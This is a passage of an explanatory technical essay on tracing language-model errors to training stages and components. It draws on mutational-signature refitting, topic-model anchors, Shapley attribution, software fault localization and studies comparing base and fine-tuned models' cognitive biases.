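Cancer geneticists have a lot of practical experience with this. Medo and colleagues tested twelve programs on artificial data with known answers. The error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of mutations, so four times the data halved it. The hardest signatures to fit were those spread evenly over many categories, especially if they also resembled other signatures. *Software Choice Matters in Mutational Signature Refitting* (Sliacky and Kovacova, 2026) compared five programs on real tumours and found that two agreed almost perfectly, while a third agreed little with any of the others. Nobody knows each signature's true share in those tumours, so the comparison can't show which program was wrong. Some of the disagreement may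 also come from differences between the programs' built-in signature libraries.

Medo and colleagues consider leaving a source off the list a bigger problem than making the list too long. When they added mutations from processes missing from the reference list, most programs divided them among the listed processes. In the invented example, suppose fine-tuning caused 80% of the errors and the engineer never considered it. The three-source calculation would still return 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and fit the profile perfectly, so the engineer would have no sign of the mistake. Using more error types than sources gives some protection, because a missing source may then leave a visible mismatch.

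### Learning the signatures from many profiles

If nobody has measured the sources' signatures, a single profile gives no information about the sources' shares. The profile (0.44, 0.39, 0.17) could be the signature of one source. Profiles from many versions of a system give more information when the shares vary between versions.

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, solved the equivalent problem for collections of documents. Each document is a mixture of topics, and each topic has its own unknown word frequencies. They assume that every topic has an anchor word, which appears reasonably often in that topic and almost never in any other. For example, "soccer" could be an anchor word for sports. Similarly, an anchor error type would come from only one source.

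Suppose only decoding produces garbled text, only pretraining produces invented birthdays, and both produce incomplete answers. Across many versions of the assistant, an engineer finds that the share of incomplete answers always equals the share of invented birthdays plus a quarter of the share of garbled text. Decoding must therefore produce one incomplete answer for every four garbled ones, so its signature is 80% garbled text and 20% incomplete answers. Pretraining must produce one incomplete answer for every invented birthday, so its signature is 50% invented birthdays and 50% incomplete answers. The engineer has worked out both signatures without tracing any individual incomplete answer to its source.

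Error taxonomies probably don't contain enough anchors. Arora and colleagues call their assumption fairly mild, but they were writing about text, where thousands of words can mark 50 to 100 topics. A later paper, *Learning Topic Models* (2021), warns that real data can easily violate the assumption. Taxonomies of language-model errors have perhaps one or two dozen categories, most of which describe symptoms that several sources could produce. Finer categories would be more likely to include anchors. Even without anchors, there may still be a unique solution, because *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) describes the anchor condition as sufficient for one but "far from necessary".

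Even when the calculation succeeds, someone still has to work out which signature belongs to which source, such as decoding. A classic theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins, which *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) restates, guarantees uniqueness only up to the order of the components. Finding documents that belong entirely to one topic, which the 2021 paper describes as an alternative to anchor words, could help. The counterpart here would be a system with only one faulty source. Engineers can make one by planting a fault in a working system, but then they are changing parts and no longer relying on the error pattern alone.

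### Faults that act together

The equation q = S w assigns each error to one source, so it cannot represent an error that requires two faults. Suppose an assistant gives 100 wrong answers because pretraining left gaps in its knowledge and the reward model gave higher scores to definite answers. Repairing only pretraining would leave 20 wrong answers, repairing only the reward model would leave 40, and repairing both would leave none. An engineer who repairs pretraining first will attribute 80 errors to pretraining and 20 to the reward model. An engineer who repairs the reward model first will attribute 60 to the reward model and 40 to pretraining. Both accounts are correct and add up to 100.

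Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when a disease has several causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites an estimate that smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together for 51.2%. Dust's share is 10.0% if it is counted second, but could be different if it is counted first. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, explain that the order changes the individual shares but not the total for a set of causes. One solution is to average each cause's share over all possible orders.

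This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. In the example it is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60 errors for pretraining and (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 for the reward model. For n sources, the value for source i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every set T of the other sources, |T| is the number of sources in the set, and v(T) is the number of errors that disappear when someone repairs every source in it. As *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes, this is the only method that satisfies four axioms. The axioms require that the shares add up to the total, sources with identical effects get equal shares, a source with no effect gets zero, and the shares for the sum of two measures equal the sum of the shares for each.

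These requirements are reasonable but optional. In the earlier case, old transcripts and an archived page were each enough to produce the wrong refund deadline. The Shapley value attributes half of the errors to each, although repairing only one would not prevent any of them. That answer might be acceptable for dividing a bill, but it could mislead an engineer who has time for only one repair.

Some evidence suggests that interactions matter in training. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment that divided arithmetic training data into eight groups and trained a model three times on each of the 256 possible subsets. The best formula that only added up the groups' effects left about 22% of the variation in results unexplained at the end of training, and up to about 66% at earlier points. The task was narrow, so we can infer little about chat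 assistants from these percentages, but they show that assigning each group a separate share of the effect can miss a good part of what training data does.

Zhang and colleagues' method for estimating the effects of training stages also adds up the separate effects of individual training steps and ignores higher-order effects. The correlation between its estimates and the results of retraining was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the stage, for a language model that detects toxic comments, and between 0.55 and 0.84 for a model that classifies photographs of faces.

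### How changing a part adds an equation

In the four-source example, fine-tuning's share could be anything from 0 to 0.8. Suppose an engineer replaces the fine-tuning examples with sound ones, repeats the rest of the training unchanged, and asks the model the same questions. The number of wrong answers falls from 1,000 to 600. If the faults do not interact, fine-tuning's share was 0.4. This gives a fourth equation for the four unknown shares, so pretraining's share was 0.3, the reward model's 0.2 and decoding's 0.1.

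The engineer would have learned nothing from many other interventions. Repairing the decoder would remove 100 errors, and replacing the whole model with a faultless one while keeping the old decoder would remove 900, but the engineer could predict both results from decoding's known share of the errors. An intervention helps identify the source only if its result depends on which of the remaining explanations is true. Replacing the fine-tuning examples met this condition because it could have removed anywhere from 0 to 800 errors.

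If the faults do interact, the 400 errors that disappeared measure what fine-tuning contributed while the other faults were present. Measuring how that contribution depends on the other faults requires a crossed comparison. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, ran one on agents with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in every module, replaced it with a stronger model in all 16 combinations of modules, and used the success rates to calculate each module's Shapley value. These values depend on the default model, because a better one would leave less for the stronger model to add. The number of combinations also doubles with every extra module, which is manageable for parts that an engineer can swap in minutes but hardly for pretraining.

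Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to give a model part of the answer and see which errors remain. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models broke questions down into connected steps. When the researchers supplied the content of the steps, the only possible errors were wrong connections between them. When they supplied the breakdown but not the answers, the models failed at answering the steps and citing evidence. With no help, eight of nine models mostly failed by using too few steps or leaving gaps in the structure. These results show where in the reasoning process a model is weak, but not which training stage caused the weakness.

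Engineers use similar reasoning to diagnose machines, which they call fault isolation. They draw up a table with a row for each measurement and a column for each fault, and they can distinguish two faults only if their columns differ. For example, a low reading from a flow meter at the end of a water pipe could mean a worn pump or a leak. A second meter beside the pump adds a row in which the two columns differ, because a worn pump reduces the flow there but a leak further along does not.

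Technicians can also swap in a part they know works. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) does the reverse for forecasts of loan losses. It starts with the actual figures for defaults, losses after default and early repayments, then replaces them with the models' estimates to see how much each estimate contributes to the error. A bank can do this because it eventually learns the actual figures. Nobody has a correct version of pretraining to swap in, so developers would have to make one.

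A finished model can't be tested as it was between training stages, but a developer who saved a copy after each stage can ask every copy the same questions to look for the stage where an error arose. An outside auditor with only query access doesn't have those copies, and may face two systems that went wrong at different stages but answer every question the same way.

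## Fault localization in software engineering

Software engineers looking for a fault often know which parts of the program ran in each test, which an error profile doesn't show. A part that ran in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones is a sensible place to look first. Spectrum-based fault localization ranks the program's parts on this basis, using the record of which parts ran (the "spectrum").

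### From test results to a ranking

An engineer starts with a set of tests, each of which runs the program on an input whose correct result is known. A tool records which components each test runs, where a component can be a line, a function or something larger. For each component, the engineer counts the failing and passing tests that ran it, and the failing and passing tests that did not. A formula combines the four counts into a suspiciousness score, and the engineer inspects the components from the highest score down.

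Two of the best-known formulas are Tarantula and Ochiai. Let f and p be the numbers of failing and passing tests that ran a component, and F and P the total numbers of failing and passing tests:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

The original Tarantula tool coloured each line of code on a scale from green (safe) to red (suspicious). The Ochiai formula came from molecular biology, according to *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026).

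Suppose an online shop's checkout program fails three tests and passes three. The fault is in the code that applies vouchers, but one of the passing tests used a voucher that the fault didn't affect.

| Component | Failing tests that ran it | Passing tests that ran it | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply voucher | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Recalculate total | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Arrange express delivery | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
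| Read basket | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Add gift wrapping | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The voucher code's Ochiai score is 3 / √(3 × 4) = 0.87. The code that reads the basket runs in every test, so its score is 3 / √(3 × 6) = 0.71.

Both formulas allow for a faulty component that runs in a passing test. *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) shows why this matters with a program that finds the middle one of three numbers. One faulty line copies the second number instead of the first. For the input 3, 3, 5 the two are equal, so the program runs the faulty line and still gives the right answer. A stricter method that rules out every line run in a passing test would rule out this one, but Tarantula gives it the highest score in the program, 0.83.

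In the checkout example, Tarantula puts express delivery first because it never ran in a passing test. But express delivery can't explain the third failure, in which it didn't run. Ochiai lowers a component's score for each failing test that didn't run it. Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues argue in *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization* (2009) that this suits software, because faulty code can run without causing a failure, but a failure always involves a fault. They tested several formulas on 162 faulty versions of small C programs, and Ochiai consistently did best. On average, an engineer could ignore more than 80% of the code.

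Each of those versions contained only one fault. When there are several, Ochiai can hide a fault that causes only some of the failures, because it gives higher scores to components that run in more of the failing tests. Suppose another component caused one of the three checkout failures by itself and never ran in a passing test. Its Ochiai score would be 1 / √(3 × 1) = 0.58, lower than that of the harmless code that reads the basket. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) addresses this problem by repeatedly selecting smaller sets of tests that make individual faults stand out. On programs with up to 32 planted faults or 14 real ones, this reduced wasted inspection by 30% to 90% compared with the best ordinary formula.

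### Components that always run together

The voucher code and the code that recalculates the total ran in exactly the same tests. Any formula based on the four counts gives them equal scores, so they form an ambiguity group. Only a test that runs one without the other can separate them, such as one in which a customer removes an item from a basket with no voucher. If that test passes, the score for the recalculation code falls to 0.77, while the score for the voucher code stays at 0.87.

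The order of the tests also affects how quickly an engineer can find a fault. *Prioritizing Tests for Fault Localization through Ambiguity Group Reduction*, by Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, gives the example of a ten-statement program that counts characters. Testers usually start with the test that runs the most code. In this program, that test runs nine of the ten statements and fails, which leaves nine suspects. The paper's method chooses tests that split ambiguity groups, which are sets of statements that the earlier tests can't tell apart. It starts with a test that runs only six statements and isolates the faulty statement after three tests, whereas the usual order takes six. The example assumes that a test fails whenever it runs the faulty statement.

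After all eight tests, the program still has two ambiguity groups. One contains the first and last statements, which run in every test. Neither is faulty here, but if one were, these tests could not show which.

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its branch coverage, the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests exercise. High coverage helps to detect faults, but may do little to locate them. Perez, Abreu and van Deursen (2017), in *A Test-suite Diagnosability Metric for Spectrum-based Fault Localization Approaches*, propose a measure of how well tests separate components:

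DDU = (1 − |1 − 2ρ|) × G × U

Here ρ is the density, the average share of components that a test runs. The first factor is highest when ρ is one half, because a test that runs all the components or none of them cannot distinguish between them. G is the diversity, the probability that two tests chosen at random run different sets of components. U is the uniqueness, the number of distinguishable groups of components divided by the number of components.

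In the checkout example, the tests ran components 19 times out of a possible 30, so ρ is 0.63 and the first factor is 0.73. If no two tests ran the same set of components, G is 1. The five components form only four distinguishable groups because the voucher and the total share one, so U is 0.8 and DDU is 0.59.

Perez and colleagues used a program to generate two sets of tests for each of 186 real bugs, one to maximise DDU and the other to maximise branch coverage. The DDU tests led to a better diagnosis for 77% of the bugs and reduced the inspection effort by 34% on average. However, their median branch coverage was 75%, compared with 85% for the other tests, so tests that are good for locating faults may exercise somewhat less of the program.

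### Changing the program and running it again

A suspiciousness score is only a correlation, so some other methods intervene in the program.

Andreas Zeller's delta debugging starts from a version of a program that works and one that fails. Suppose the checkout worked last week and programmers have made eight changes since. An engineer applies the first four changes to last week's version and runs the failing test. If the test still fails, the cause is among those four. If it passes, the engineer tries the other four. Halving the set twice more leaves one change.

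Sometimes neither half of the changes causes the failure on its own. Suppose there are eight changes and the failure requires both change 3 and change 6. The test passes with only the first four changes, and also with only the last four. The algorithm then divides the changes into smaller groups and leaves out one group at a time. Without changes 1 and 2 the test still fails, so the algorithm can discard them. Without changes 3 and 4 it passes, so at least one of them must stay. The search ends with changes 3 and 6, because removing either one makes the failure disappear. The algorithm can therefore find changes that cause a failure only in combination, which an engineer would miss by testing each change separately.

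The differences can also be lines of an input file or values in memory. The method depends on having a version that works, a clear test of failure and quick trials. A prompt in an assistant's scaffold usually meets these conditions, although random sampling means that each version needs several runs. A fine-tuning set of a million examples does not, because each trial would require retraining the model, and finding even a single responsible example would take about 20 rounds of halving.

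Mutation-based localization needs no working version of the program. A tool makes a small change, called a mutant, to one statement at a time, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and reruns the tests after each change. The MUSE technique treats a statement as suspicious if changing it makes failing tests pass and seldom makes passing tests fail. Another technique, Metallaxis, counts any change in a test's outcome, including a different error message, and puts the counts into the Ochiai formula.

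Mutation-based techniques distinguish code that affected the result from code that merely ran, but they take far more computing time because every mutant requires another run of the tests. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) needed more than 100,000 hours of processor time to compute the scores for 3,390 faults.

Intervening does not guarantee a better ranking. Jones and Harrold compared Tarantula with Cause Transitions, a technique that searches for the relevant difference in memory between a passing run and a failing run. Tarantula consistently did better on the same set of programs. But researchers had planted the faults in those programs, and results on planted faults turned out to be poor predictors of results on real ones.

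### Planted faults and real ones

By 2016, mutation-based techniques seemed to have a large advantage. *Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques* (2016) cites a result in which MUSE was 25 times as precise as localization based on which statements ran. Pearson and colleagues checked such claims by comparing seven techniques on faults in six well-known Java programs. They used 2,995 artificial faults, which a tool created by altering single statements, and 310 real faults that programmers had made and later fixed.

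On the artificial faults, Metallaxis had the best average score. An engineer following its ranking would have to inspect 4.3% of the statements before reaching a faulty one, compared with 5.1% for Ochiai. On the real faults, the figures were 4.1% for Ochiai, 7.5% for Metallaxis and 20.6% for MUSE. The researchers also tested ten published claims that one technique was better than another. On real faults, the order of the two techniques was reversed for four of the claims, and the other six showed no statistically significant difference.

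Part of the explanation is that a second mutation can often undo an artificial fault. If the tool created the fault by turning a plus sign into a minus sign, the localizer will eventually try turning it back, and every failing test will pass. Almost no real fault can be fixed so simply. About 10% of the real faults also involved statements that the tool could not mutate, so the mutation-based techniques ranked those statements last. These cases made Metallaxis's average much worse, although it usually ranked the faulty statement slightly higher than the other techniques did.

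Researchers who plant faults in a language-model system to learn their signatures may develop a method that misses faults that arise naturally. For example, a batch of deliberately corrupted fine-tuning examples may be much easier to recognise than the subtle bias of an ordinary batch.

The best technique in the study averaged a mutation-based score with a spectrum-based one. It ranked at least one of the statements that needed correction in the top five for 36% of real faults and in the top ten for 45%, compared with 30% and 39% for DStar, a close relative of Ochiai. It ranked all of those statements in the top ten for only 26% of faults. Changing the formula made little difference, even though most earlier papers had concentrated on it.

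### Do ranked lists help programmers?

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso asked 34 graduate students to find two faults. One, in the game Tetris, made square blocks rise instead of rotating. The other, which was harder to find, was in NanoXML, a program that reads structured text files. Some students had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula, while others used only ordinary debugging tools.

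The list did not significantly shorten the average time for either task. Among the ten strongest students, those with the list solved the Tetris task in 8 minutes 51 seconds on average, compared with 14 minutes 28 seconds for those without it. The list did not help even these students on NanoXML, the harder task, although the researchers had expected it to help more there. Several students stopped using the list on NanoXML because they found too many false leads in it.

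Moving the faulty statement up or down the list had no significant effect either. The researchers lowered it from 7th to 35th place in Tetris and raised it from 83rd to 16th in NanoXML. Only ten students took part in this comparison, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the students jumped around the list looking for statements that fitted their own theories, which might make rank matter less than researchers had assumed. Some found the Tetris fault by starting from a different statement in the same function.

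Students also did not always recognise the fault when they saw it. Of ten students who clicked on the faulty statement, only one stopped using the list at that point. The others continued for another ten minutes on average. An engineer may therefore need an explanation before acting on a correct diagnosis, probably even more so for a diagnosis such as "fine-tuning" than for a single line of code.

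The list may also have helped students avoid repairs that stop a failure without removing the fault. The Tetris fault was a wrong setting for the number of positions a square can take. Several students without the list left that setting alone and changed the rotation code to get around it. No student who used the list proposed such a repair.

### Localizers that read the code

Language models can use information that a spectrum leaves out, including the code itself, the error message and function names. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Fault Localization via Graph-Based Retrieval and Reflexion* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called LLM4FL. One agent picks out suspicious functions from those that the failing tests ran. A second follows the calls between functions and ranks the functions, and a third criticises and revises the ranking.

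The researchers tested the system on 675 real faults from 14 Java projects, at a cost of about five cents per fault. It ranked the faulty function first 18.55% more often than AutoFL, an earlier localizer based on a language model, and 4.82% more often than SoapFL, another such localizer. It also beat two systems trained specifically to locate faults. These results are for whole functions, which are easier to find than the individual statements in Pearson and colleagues' study. The models available in late 2026 are much stronger, so the figures probably understate what such a localizer could do now.

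The order of the functions in the input changed the model's rate of correct first choices by up to 22%, even though the model eventually examined all of them. A spectrum formula gives the same scores in any order. An engineer who uses a language model for diagnosis should therefore shuffle the candidates and ask again, because a confident answer may depend on which candidate came first.

Like the older formulas, *LLM4FL* relies on a record of which functions the failing tests ran. A chatbot's wrong answers come with no such record, so *LLM4FL*'s success on Java programs is weak evidence that a model could use those answers to identify the training stage responsible.

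### Why training stages tie

Suppose the shop collects three wrong answers and three right ones from its assistant and marks which sources were active for each. Pretraining, fine-tuning and the reward model had all shaped the model's weights before it gave any of the six answers, so all three were active every time. Each therefore gets an Ochiai score of 0.71, and they form an ambiguity group.

The tie does not depend on the number of answers. For any source that is always active, f = F and p = P, so the formula becomes

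Ochiai = √(F / (F + P))

This score is the square root of the system's failure rate. If the assistant gets one answer in ten wrong, pretraining, fine-tuning and the reward model each score 0.32. Asking more questions measures the failure rate more precisely but doesn't help identify which stage is at fault. Tarantula scores all three at 0.5 whatever the failure rate.

The ranking can also place parts too high when they are active only some of the time. Suppose the scaffold fetched the same refund page for all three wrong answers and one of the right ones. The page scores 0.87 and ranks above every training stage. If it is the archived page with the old deadline, the ranking is correct. But the scores would be the same if the page were accurate and the scaffold fetched it only for refund questions, which pretraining left the model poorly prepared to answer. The high score is a good reason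 to remove the page and ask again, but it does not show that the training was sound.

Some faults consist of missing code, so there is no faulty statement to rank. Pearson and colleagues cite a figure that about 30% of real bug fixes add code without changing any existing code. They had to work out by hand where the missing code could have gone. A fact that never appeared in a language model's pretraining text is a similar omission, and no record of the model's active parts would contain it.

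Spectrum-based localization becomes useful again when different runs use different parts. The pages a scaffold fetches, the tools it calls and the server that handles a request can vary from one question to the next. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies Tarantula to failures of models that control robots, using small cubes of space as the components. FAMAS, a method for groups of agents, uses similar counts to find suspicious steps in their trajectories.

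Even a scaffold can contain parts that are always active together. Coding agents often use "skills", packages of written instructions for a particular kind of task. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie et al., 2026) points out that an agent loads a skill document as a whole, so no record shows which instructions it followed. The paper's method, SkillMorph, therefore scores the agent's actions, which vary. It runs each task several times and looks for actions that are more common in failed runs. A language model then traces those actions back to the instructions that probably led to them.

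In one task, an agent stored a document through one database connection and searched for it through another, where it was not visible. In another, the agent's server failed to shut down when its input closed. SkillMorph traced both problems to gaps in the same reference file and added the missing rules. A third task, which had played no part in the revision, had failed in both ways under the original instructions but succeeded when rerun with the new ones. The rerun gave direct evidence that the instructions mattered, whereas the action scores had only suggested where to look.

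A developer can also tell training stages apart by training models with different versions of each stage. Suppose a developer combines two pretrained models with two fine-tuning sets to make four assistants, and only the two that used the first fine-tuning set give the wrong refund deadline. That set scores 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1, while each pretrained model scores 0.5 because it appears in one wrong assistant and one right one. The formula can separate the stages only because the developer trained all four assistants, and the results are clear enough that the formula is hardly needed.

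### Repairing one component at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, devised a way to test a repair before building it. They studied a system that captions photographs using three machine-learning components in sequence. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the picture. A language model, much simpler than today's and unable to see the picture, turns the words into possible captions. A reranker then chooses the caption that fits the picture best.

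Every component affects nearly every caption, so counting which ones ran would not show which was at fault. Instead, for 1,000 images, the researchers paid people online to correct one component's output, for example by deleting an object that was not in the picture. They then fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components, and asked people to judge the new caption.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
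|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but improving the reranker helped more. They would not have learned this from the profile of the errors. Unsatisfactory captions scored worst on accuracy and detail, which could happen because the detector detects the wrong objects or because the reranker picks the wrong sentence.

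Nushi and colleagues call the components of an image-captioning system entangled because each one's performance depends on the others. In one case, the caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had suggested the word with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. The researchers concluded that nobody could separate the three components' contributions to the error.

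Correcting a component could make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it produced a caption about a person instead. Across all the images, correcting only the detector's list of activities reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. An engineer who saw only that result might conclude that the detector's activities had been fine, when the language model could not use the better list.

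Overall, the three corrections raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points when made separately, a total of 27.5, and by 29.1 points when made together. Their effects almost added up on average, even though the corrections interacted strongly in individual cases. Average effects are therefore not enough to identify the cause of a particular error, even when they look additive.

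Correcting and testing all three components cost $1,850, which made the method practical for a system of this size. The method requires components with clear inputs and outputs that people can read and correct. For example, someone can replace a page fetched by the shop's search tool with the current policy and run the assistant again. But a training stage outputs billions of weights, which nobody can correct by hand.

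## Telling pretraining errors from fine-tuning errors

Pretraining and fine-tuning adjust the same weights, so a wrong answer alone does not show which stage caused it. An investigator might still tell the two apart by using theory to predict, before looking at the errors, what kind of mistake one stage should cause. The best-known prediction of this kind is based on the task a model is trained to do in pretraining.

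### A signature predicted from the training task

A base model learns to predict text, so it should be better at producing probable text than improbable text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this should affect a model's accuracy even on tasks where probability is irrelevant to the right answer. One of their tasks was to decode a simple cipher by shifting every letter back a fixed number of places. Each message has one right answer, and a program that followed the rule would decode nonsense as accurately as a proverb.

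Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of the argument:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer except the right one, so the second would make no difference. When a model applies the cipher imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the most ordinary sentence among them has an advantage.

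In one study that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

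Rare versions of a task were also harder than common ones. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common in internet text as one that shifts by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that had not been planned from the start when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent but has almost nothing to do with the message.

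This signature is a relationship between accuracy and probability, so an investigator can find it only by choosing questions whose answers differ in probability. Sorting errors into types would not reveal it. The prediction also came before the results, which makes it more convincing than an explanation fitted to an error profile afterwards.

GPT-4's sensitivity to probability is weaker evidence about the training stage than about the training objective. McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction and left fine-tuning for later work because pretraining lasts much longer. But fine-tuning on example replies also trains a model to predict the next token, so it could produce the same sensitivity. The study did not compare GPT-4 with a version from before fine-tuning.

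OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, so it offered a partial test of whether later training removes the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the effect remained. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

o1 had much less trouble with rare versions of tasks than earlier models did, but this was partly because the tests were too easy. On a harder test, sorting words that all began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. For acronyms, its accuracy was 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare one. Counting errors would have missed this difficulty because o1 made almost none.

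McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for o1's remaining sensitivity to probability. Any system that generates text by prediction may favour probable text. Alternatively, o1 may compare several lines of reasoning and favour those that end in a plausible answer, in which case reinforcement learning could be part of the cause. OpenAI has published too little about o1 for anyone to decide between these explanations.

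Newer models show a related weakness. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine state-of-the-art models genuine riddles and questions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the imitations. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 well-known logic puzzles in 149 ways. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but often repeated the remembered solution when it no longer fitted. These tests compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones and don't measure the probability of the answers, so they support the 2023 prediction only indirectly. Famous riddles could also appear in fine-tuning data.

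A more direct test would be to count how often the right and wrong answers occur in the pretraining text. Hu and colleagues, who wrote the questions about pairs of similar scientists, theorize that a model tends to take a shortcut when the wrong combination is more frequent in that text than the right one. Checking this requires the pretraining text, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-4 or o1.

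### Before and after fine-tuning

Another approach is to ask a base model and its fine-tuned version the same questions. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did this with experiments that psychologists had used to find irrational patterns in human decisions. In a test of the certainty effect, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000. People tend to switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain, though the other option is still worth more on average. In a test of belief bias, the model judges whether an argument is logically valid, and the researchers check whether a believable conclusion affects its answer.

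The bias score is the rate at which a model picks the target option when the tempting element is present, minus the rate when it is absent. A model that picks the target option in 90% of questions with the tempting element and 70% of questions without it scores 0.20.

| Base model and tuned version | Certainty effect, before | Certainty effect, after | Belief bias (valid arguments), before | Belief bias (valid arguments), after |
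|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci, text-davinci-003 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Mistral, Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Fine-tuning appears to be the source of the errors, but the base models' low scores could also reflect incompetence. A model that did not understand the questions and picked options at random would also score zero, because the temptation would not change its choices. The researchers also had to measure the two kinds of model differently. They read the tuned models' choices from the text the models wrote, but the base models tended to respond with more questions, so for those they compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers.

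*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) studied models as annotators of human perspectives. A base version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters gave valid responses to only 19 of 120 items. Tuned models had larger systematic errors than base models of the same size, but their answers varied much less. This suggests that more consistent errors may be a sign of fine-tuning. The researchers call this soft evidence and say that a decisive test would have to vary pretraining and fine-tuning independently.

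### Swapping the fine-tuning sets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, who had worked together on *Instructed to Bias*, later ran a crossed comparison of this kind in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and OLMo's developers had used it to fine-tune their model. Flan combines over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format and had been used to fine-tune T5.

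The researchers fine-tuned both models on both sets, using three random seeds for each combination, which produced twelve models. The seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning adds. The models tuned on Flan should have similar biases if the instruction data caused them, while the six versions of T5 should have similar biases if pretraining did.

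The two original models suited the test because some of their biases had opposite signs. The tuned OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias for valid arguments, while the tuned T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. After the swap, scores stayed negative for most of the OLMo models and positive for most of the T5 models.

The full test covered 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark with 1,000 test cases for each bias. A model's 32 scores form its bias vector. The researchers grouped these vectors first by pretrained model and then by instruction data, and measured how compact and how separate the groups were. For comparison, they also grouped the vectors at random and with K-means, an algorithm that uses only the scores.

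| Measure | Grouped by pretrained model | Grouped by instruction data | K-means | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette (higher is better) | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.104 | 0.014 |
| Calinski–Harabasz (higher is better) | 2.753 | 1.651 | 2.530 | 1.069 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 2.036 | 2.648 | 1.850 | 3.285 |
| Average distance within groups | 1.183 | 1.235 | 1.203 | 1.253 |
| Average distance between groups | 1.327 | 1.282 | 1.334 | 1.267 |

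Grouping by pretrained model did better than grouping by instruction data on every measure. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, while models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer. The groups still overlap a great deal. The silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other, was only 0.104 on a scale that goes up to 1.

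A finer version of the test used 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario. The silhouette scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both significantly better than chance. Fine-tuning also influenced these biases, but less than pretraining did.

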